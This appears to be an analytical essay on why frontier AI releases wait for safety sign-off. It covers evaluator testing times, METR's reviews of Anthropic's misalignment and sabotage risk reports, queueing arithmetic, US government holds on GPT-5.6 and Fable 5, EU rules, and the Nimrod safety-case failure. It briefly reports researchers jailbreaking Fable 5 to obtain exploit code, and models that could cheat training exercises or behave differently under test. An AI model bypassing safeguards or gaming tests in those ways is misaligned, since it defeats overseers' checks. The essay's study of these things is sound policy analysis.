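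The counterexamples are weaker than the other objections. The second is the 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. That is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike failure qualifies. Both failures were also accidents. They show that ordinary checks can miss one bad change. Those checks might still catch a model that kept trying to do harm, although one missed change might be enough to cause it.

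Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. If it was only research, nobody was waiting for it to be signed off. Their review is dated 27 April 2026, ten months after the model card (a summary of the model and its tests) they consulted, so it could not have delayed the release.

The three months also overstate how long a review has to take, because the reviewers spent most of that time on other things. Four person-months is about 80 working days, so six people working full-time could in principle finish in 13 or 14 working days. They would need longer, since some steps depend on others and the developer needs time to answer questions. The figure also covers only one round of criticism, and Barrett and colleagues left open how many rounds a review would need and whether each could go faster.

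Rejecting a safety case can take much less time than accepting one. The reviewers wrote that if they had been in close contact with Google DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the safety case over problems they found very early and asked for the missing information. To accept it, they would have had to work through every step.

Some of the four person-months went on supplying what the developer had left out, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how harm could happen. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, saw this as a general problem. She wrote that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Until such claims and methods exist, each reviewer has to decide what to check and when to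 stop.

### Testing time and the 20-day guideline

According to Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by miclchen, evaluators need at least 20 business days for most kinds of test and most of the large-scale risks that the Code covers. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, has the same figure but applies it to "substantially novel systems", so a small upgrade might need less time.

The table compares this with the times in miclchen's list, most of which come from system cards or evaluators' reports. The last row uses SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weekday figures are approximate.

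| Model | Evaluator | Time reported | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | 5 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
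| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

None of these evaluations lasted 20 weekdays. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 weekdays before its release but evaluated it for only three weeks. It is unclear whether METR still had access to the model on launch day.

The figures are not always comparable. For OpenAI's o3, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree only if the system card counted working days. Developers often don't disclose how long evaluation took, so the models with published figures may not be typical.

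Claude Opus 4.6 had the shortest test in the table. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided it needed to develop further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had one week to test the model.

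Apollo's shortage of time did not visibly delay the release. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had to fit Anthropic's schedule. The UK institute got access seven days before the launch, and Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". That release was not visibly delayed either. The evaluators did as much as they could in the time available, or declined to give a verdict.

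### Reviews that arrive after the release

Reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments have come even later. The first was part of a trial run. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage by the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer was very low but not negligible. After seeing drafts with and without the confidential passages, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day as the report, in October, when the models were already in use.

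The first version of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report that METR reviewed was dated 11 February, six days after the model's release. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published its reviews on 12 March, five weeks after the release. METR's criticism of the staff survey followed on 8 May, three months after the release.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had in July and claimed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that claim on 20 October. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

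METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. An argument that depends on models' limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, so METR's agreement about the July models may not apply to their successors.

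METR had much more access for its next review, which looked at whether AI was automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have misjudged whether they had crossed it, and the public learned of this possibility 16 weeks after 15 July.

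Claude Opus 4.6 was on sale throughout both of METR's reviews, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for months before Barrett and colleagues published their review. These dates are evidence against the idea that developers finish their safety cases and then wait for outsiders to approve them. Anthropic didn't break a promise by releasing first, because its policy doesn't require a METR review before each release.

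Outside testing usually happens before release, so it could cause a delay. However, testers often work while the developer is still running its own tests. If METR had finished testing GPT-5 a week earlier, OpenAI might still have launched it on the day it did.

### What a queue would do

A simple calculation, using invented numbers and only one reviewer, shows how long developers could wait if they had to queue for a review.

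Let *S* be the average length of a review and *λ* the average number of models that arrive at random times each week. The reviewer is busy for a fraction *u* = *λS* of the time. Let *W* be the average wait before a review starts.

By Little's formula, the line contains *λW* models on average, and each needs a review of length *S*. A new arrival has to wait for all of these. There is also a chance *u* that the reviewer is in the middle of a review. If review lengths are so variable that the time already spent gives no clue to the time left, the rest of that review will take another *S* on average. So

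*W* = *λW* × *S* + *u* × *S* = *uW* + *uS*

and therefore

*W* = *S* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

With reviews that take two weeks on average, the waits are:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 18 weeks |
| 95% | 38 weeks |

If the reviewer were busy 90 per cent of the time, a developer would wait 18 weeks for two weeks of work. The reviewer would still be idle for the other tenth of the time because models arrive at irregular intervals. If every review took exactly two weeks, all the waits in the table would halve, because the reviewer would on average be halfway through the current review when a new model arrived.

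Now suppose that developers refuse to wait and release a model without review whenever the reviewer is busy. The reviewer alternates between reviews that last *S* on average and idle periods that last 1/*λ* on average, and so is busy for this share of the time:

*S*/(*S* + 1/*λ*) = *λS*/(1 + *λS*)

That is also the share of models that go unreviewed. If models arrive at the rate that produced the 18-week wait, *λS* is 0.9. About 47 per cent of models (0.9/1.9) would then be released without review, though no release would be late.

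The record for 2025 and 2026 looks more like the second version, although developers have usually shortened outside testing rather than skipped it. Demand for evaluators is likely to grow because the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). If the number of evaluators doesn't keep up, waits will grow or reviews will become less thorough.

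### Access and independence

A review may also be short because the reviewers were allowed to see little. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing.

METR had far more access for its November work, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Deeper access probably made those conclusions better founded, but outsiders have to take more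 of them on trust.

That trust depends on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

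METR's reviews contain serious criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence against the suspicion that friendship makes METR lenient. They don't resolve the objection about authority, because METR could call Anthropic's evidence inadequate but could not stop Anthropic from selling the model.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation, and that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes the accounts both sides gave a week later.

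OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

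Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If that is right, employees may check every answer to an evaluator with a lawyer, which would slow reviews. They may also tell evaluators less, which would make reviews quicker but worse.

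In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) noted that developers can currently heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. They proposed a more formal system in which auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors.

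They also described four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. The second level, which they recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and has them examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

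Assessing the whole company could separate part of the work from any single release. METR tried this in a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that the four companies used internally, over a fixed period from 16 February to 16 March.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes, including new releases. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems, so auditors should state the conditions under which it holds. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months later, before a three-month review begun at launch could have finished.

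## Government review before release

Unlike METR, a government can stop a release. In June 2026, the US government delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 when OpenAI was ready to release it. Two weeks earlier, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale.

### GPT-5.6

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the Trump administration wanted the company to release its next model first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer" in the meantime. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traced the request to talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. She described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

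OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. About 20 partners had access, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated in The Stack. The Decoder reported that the Commerce Department approved a public launch after its testing centre, CAISI, ran additional tests. The general release came on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

The delay was therefore 13 days. Outsiders know what the developer had planned in this case because Altman wrote on 26 June that the preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on".

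This is the closest known case to "relatively done" work. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards. That work included a search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, which used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI had also judged the model below its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Nobody has reported a flaw or a repair that would account for the 13 days. Faster tests at CAISI might have shortened them, but more work at OpenAI probably would not have.

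Some work did continue during the preview. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI planned further attacks by human experts and wanted to learn whether its safeguards blocked too many legitimate requests. It also gave its uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a "phased release", but Altman's statement suggests that OpenAI would have launched widely despite that uncertainty.

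OpenAI objected to this kind of review becoming the default because the review kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company cooperated because it thought doing so was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, the company received a government export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

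Those 19 days can't count as a gap between finished safety work and release, because they were a recall of a model Anthropic had already signed off on and launched.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then reworked the safeguards by training a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

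It is unclear whether the repair ended the recall. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If so, the old safeguards may have been good enough.

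The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* instead links the decision to security commitments Anthropic had made. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complained that the administration had never explained why it lifted the controls.

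Working with the government before launch did not protect Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company tested the safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others for thousands of hours in total. But according to Sexton, the officials who heard about the Amazon report had not taken part in those evaluations. A developer can satisfy one part of the government and still have another part shut its model down.

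### The executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the recall, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides where the threshold lies, based on classified tests of a model's cyber abilities.
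- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The same section of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes them as coming before a public release. If a developer used all 30 days and then had a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did. The developer could run its own tests during that time, so not all 43 days would be delay. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),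 an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

GPT-5.6 was ready before this framework existed. The administration finished the framework around the start of August but did not plan to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). According to leaked details, the government would keep models in high-security environments during a 30-day review, log everyone who used them, and involve officials from several parts of the administration (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Participating companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can see the full rules, according to TMD. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

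### The Accord's deadlines

On 29 September, Trump signed a separate arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contains voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They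 face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

None of these deadlines is tied to the release of a particular model, and no reported term requires an auditor's approval before a launch.

### Why the wait is hard to forecast

When the standard for approval is public, a developer can estimate the remaining time from the work left. If it needs 2,302 clean tests and can run 500 a day, it will finish in five days unless one fails. If officials don't reveal the standard, the developer can't list the remaining tasks, and finishing the ones it knows about may not bring approval any closer.

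*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected its preview to last a couple of weeks. The company was right, but there were no binding release standards at the time, so this was a forecast of what officials would do. Anthropic had even less information at first. The letter ordering the recall gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to work out from other evidence which jailbreak the government meant.

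Unlike ordinary work, such a wait may get no closer to its end as time passes. Suppose officials have a one-in-ten chance of approving a model on any given day. The average wait is then ten days. If nine days pass without an answer, the average remaining wait is still ten days, because nothing in those nine days made approval more likely. In this case, Hartree's joke that the time remaining "tends to become constant" would be literally true.

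It gets worse if the developer doesn't know how quickly officials work. Suppose the daily chance of approval is equally likely to be one in five or one in 20, which gives average waits of five and 20 days. At the start, the developer should expect to wait 12.5 days, halfway between the two. After ten days of silence, it is about 85 per cent likely that the officials are the slow kind:

0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.85

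After ten days without approval, the expected remaining wait is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 5, or nearly 18 days, which is longer than the developer expected to wait on the first day.

The order sets no deadline for officials to finish a review, though one would help. The government can get access at most 30 days before release, and the order leaves open what happens if officials still have doubts at the end of that period and whether a changed model needs a new review. OpenAI gave SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days before launch. If a change like that had restarted a 30-day review, the launch would have been delayed by 19 days.

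Companies that have seen the framework may know the answers and can probably plan better than outsiders. But a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A developer couldn't use testing to predict how long it would take to win that approval.

### Mandatory vetting or undeclared licensing

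Sexton argued that Congress should make vetting mandatory. The US already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them, he wrote, whereas an AI company can walk away from voluntary review at any time. CAISI's $15 million budget is also too small for it to assess models systematically. He wanted at least $100 million a year for CAISI and considered two bodies that could do the vetting:

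| Who would vet models | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Clear government authority; easier access to classified information | Agencies can take years, while developers release models every few months; the White House could interfere |
| Private auditors licensed by the government | More distance from politics; closer to the industry's pace | Developers would pay them, so they could become rubber stamps; harder access to classified information |

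Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, a private auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton's main criticism was that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

He also suspected that the administration was treating Anthropic more harshly than its rivals, because it had taken no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken that comparison, although a request to delay a launch is much milder than an order to withdraw a product.

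Other critics think that the US already has a licensing system in effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* draws the same conclusion from the sequence of events. The order disclaimed any licence, the government withdrew Fable 5 ten days later, and OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after that. On this view, the withdrawal of Fable 5 was an implicit threat to every other developer.

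The reply in Just Security is that a real permit system would need a statutory basis, which the order doesn't claim, and that courts would quickly block a system without one. That may be legally correct, but it gave little protection in practice, because the government used export controls against Fable 5 instead and Anthropic complied the same day.

There is less evidence that this has become a regular system. Both known interventions came before the framework was finished, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave other reasons for the delays they announced that autumn. However, the reviews are confidential, so the public might never hear about a hold that a developer chose not to mention.

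The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Sexton himself wrote that a standing government veto over releases is "already the status quo". The Center for American Progress accepted that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wanted Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could easily make the average wait longer than GPT-5.6's 13 days, but developers could plan for it if the tests were published and the decision had a deadline.

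### Delays in Europe

Europe has a longer record of late releases, and most of the delays had little to do with whether a model was dangerous. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent arrived later in the EU than in the US, or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

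GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. That is about what the two percentages add up to, so a model that was late in both markets apparently counts twice. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed the cases as follows:

- In 56 cases, regulation was the main cause, though not necessarily the only one. Data protection law was the biggest barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than those that handle text.
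- In nine cases, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that was not ready.
- The other three fit neither count.

The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thought the EU had enforced its version more aggressively and taken longer to explain how it applied to language models. A company that is unsure how a regulator will interpret the law may hold a model back even if no official has to review or approve it.

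These delays are also weak evidence about safety sign-off, because the developers had already released the models in the US. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days after the US, but European software developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as Americans.

Delays have become less common. GovAI found no late or missing public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026, and suggested that US national security concerns might now be the greater obstacle to European access.

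GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must write a Model Report before placing one of the most capable models on the EU market, but the Code doesn't require it to get a permit. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and documents how the company assessed and reduced them. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators.

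The company must give this report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release. It can take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for the office to approve the report before releasing the model. A launch could still be delayed if the company hasn't finished writing the report.

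Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about these models, evaluate them, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with Fable 5, a developer could release a model on time and lose the right to sell it afterwards. Some companies might also wait for informal reassurance from the AI Office before launching, to avoid a fine, but GovAI's data end too early to show whether any have.

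## Ways to shorten the wait, and the danger of signing with items open

The quickest way to end a wait for sign-off is to sign before the work is finished. In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence received a safety case for the Nimrod, an ageing reconnaissance aircraft. Ministry staff signed it off with many of the hazards in it still unresolved. Two years later, one of those hazards destroyed a Nimrod and killed all 14 people on board.

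### The Nimrod safety case

The aircraft, XV230, was on a routine mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounted in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew got the first warnings within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the government's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic system for putting out fires.

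The design flaws behind the fire were introduced between about 1969 and 1989, and the safety case was the best chance to find them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

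BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, so together they make up less than 70 per cent. The fire hazard from the hot pipe, H73, was in both.

The safety case got through like this:

1. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
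2. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the most important meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
3. The Ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It signed too.
4. The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself, and put H73 down as "Tolerable".

A hot-air duct of the same kind had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, about four months before the work on the safety case ended. The review called this a missed "wake up call".

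### How a nearly finished document passed for a finished argument

A count of closed hazards is a poor measure of safety. Suppose three of an aircraft's hazards could each destroy it, and engineers close hazards in random order. When they have closed 60 per cent of the list, the chance that all three dangerous ones are closed is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. In practice the chance may be lower, because people tend to leave the hardest items until last.

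The people working on the Nimrod assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which gave them a reason not to worry about the rest of the list. If that had been true, closing the open hazards would have been only paperwork. The signatures then made the open hazards harder to notice, because anyone who saw QinetiQ's approval could reasonably think that an independent expert had checked the analysis.

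An engineer can close a hazard by showing that it is under control or by changing its label, and both have the same effect on a progress report. The project team relabeled H73, which did not make the pipe any cooler.

The Nimrod safety case had all its signatures even though much of the work was missing, whereas "relatively done" work lacks only a signature.

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. The Nimrod had been in service for decades, so no launch depended on the signature. Refusing to sign would have saved lives only if it had led someone to fix or ground the aircraft. Engineers could also have found the danger by tracing where fuel could go and which pipes were hot. AI developers have no such way of inspecting a model, so they could read every page of a safety case and still miss the flaw.

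BAE Systems also hid its open items. OpenAI had an item open when it judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient, as it was still running new attacks on them. But it disclosed this, so outsiders could object.

The "safe anyway" assumption carries over better. A developer that has released several models without a disaster may start to treat the next safety case as a formality.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, and wanted the people who operate the equipment to help write them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained that people tended to write safety cases to show that a system was safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe. He had proposed calling them "risk cases" for this reason. The Ministry and other authorities later considered risk cases and rejected them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli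 and Morgan, 2026). A new name also would not have fixed QinetiQ's failure to read the reports.

### Matching the remedy to the delay

Each of the safer ways to shorten the wait works on a different part of it. Suppose a developer finds a flaw late and needs 20 days to retrain and retest its model. Meanwhile, its outside evaluator is busy and can't deliver a verdict for 25 days. The executives then argue for 15 days about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the launch is 40 days late.

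| What the developer changes | Rework | Wait for evaluator | Argument | Launch delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 days | 25 days | 15 days | 40 days |
| Finds the flaw during training | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Gets an evaluator at once | 20 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Does both | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Agrees the acceptable risk beforehand, but does neither of the others | 20 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Finding the flaw early saves no time by itself, because the evaluator is still busy. Ending the wait for the evaluator saves only five days alone, but making both changes saves 25. Neither change shortens the executives' argument, which takes 15 days.

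### Starting the safety case during development

A developer can reduce late rework by starting the safety case while still building the system. In its guidance on managing safety, the UK's Ministry of Defence tells project teams to do this. While a team is still settling its requirements, it assesses each competing design, identifies the hazards over the system's whole life and documents how it would control them. The ministry's procedure for safety cases has separate sections on removing caveats and on what to do if a system turns out not to be safe enough.

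Much of a frontier AI safety case doesn't depend on the final version of the model. Before training ends, the developer can define severe harm, list the ways it could happen and describe who will use the model. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case had to supply some of this themselves. If a safety case takes 40 days of work and 25 of them go to this part, doing it during training leaves 15 days of work at the end. If a late flaw then required a new checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat up to 15 days of work, while the other 25 days' work would mostly remain valid.

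*The Agile Safety Case* (2018), by Thor Myklebust and Tor Stålhane, applies the same idea to teams that build software in short rounds. The team extends the safety case along with the software in each round, so that safety evidence becomes part of the Definition of Done. This suits a language model less well than software with separate components, where evidence about one component can survive changes to another, because further training can make evidence from earlier rounds outdated.

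The Ministry's guidance shows that phased safety cases are an established practice, but it doesn't measure how much time they save. Cooper's simulations of other kinds of project are better evidence that finding flaws early shortens a schedule.

Phases also create handovers, and the Nimrod safety case failed at a handover. BAE Systems left hazards open at the end of its two phases, with vague recommendations for "further work", and the project team closed them in the third. A phased safety case needs a rule that an open item stays open until someone produces evidence, whichever team is responsible for the item.

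### The critique from safety engineering

In a critique published in March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly propose to write one when the model is ready, and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong.

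Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests such as simulated bird strikes are one step among many.

They found smaller problems too. In one published template, the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested on test results, with no argument for why those results were enough. They warned that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", the term Haddon-Cave used for the culture that produced the Nimrod documents.

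Their alternative is an illustrative safety case for two dangers: that a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and that a model could appear to share its developers' aims when it does not. For each, the argument covers what the developer did in training, at release and afterwards.

This would help reduce rework, because staff would have to think about a danger while they could still change the training. The aviation comparison works less well for the argument itself. Engineers can often calculate how a thicker part changes the chance of failure, but AI developers can't reliably predict how a change in training data will alter a model's behaviour, so they depend more on testing than aircraft designers do. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this, writing that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well for AI.

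They also object to splitting a safety case into components, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at different stages affect one another. The same objection applies to some phased safety cases. A developer could have a sound document for each stage but nobody responsible for the whole.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training six months after this critique, on 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Bu's account describes three parts to the technical argument:

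- **Training.** Staff check the data and use AI agents to find and repair faulty exercises that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Staff secure the sandboxes in which models run and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. They keep records of what the models do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Alerts about possible misbehaviour have deadlines. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

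The automatic pause gives staff a strong reason to answer alerts during training. If nobody answers, the run stops, and the people who want it to continue have to deal with the alert. By contrast, OpenAI's executives can approve a release without waiting for a slow adviser.

OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. The Nimrod project had no working equivalent. Nobody reopened the analysis of H73 after the duct burst in 2004, though they should have.

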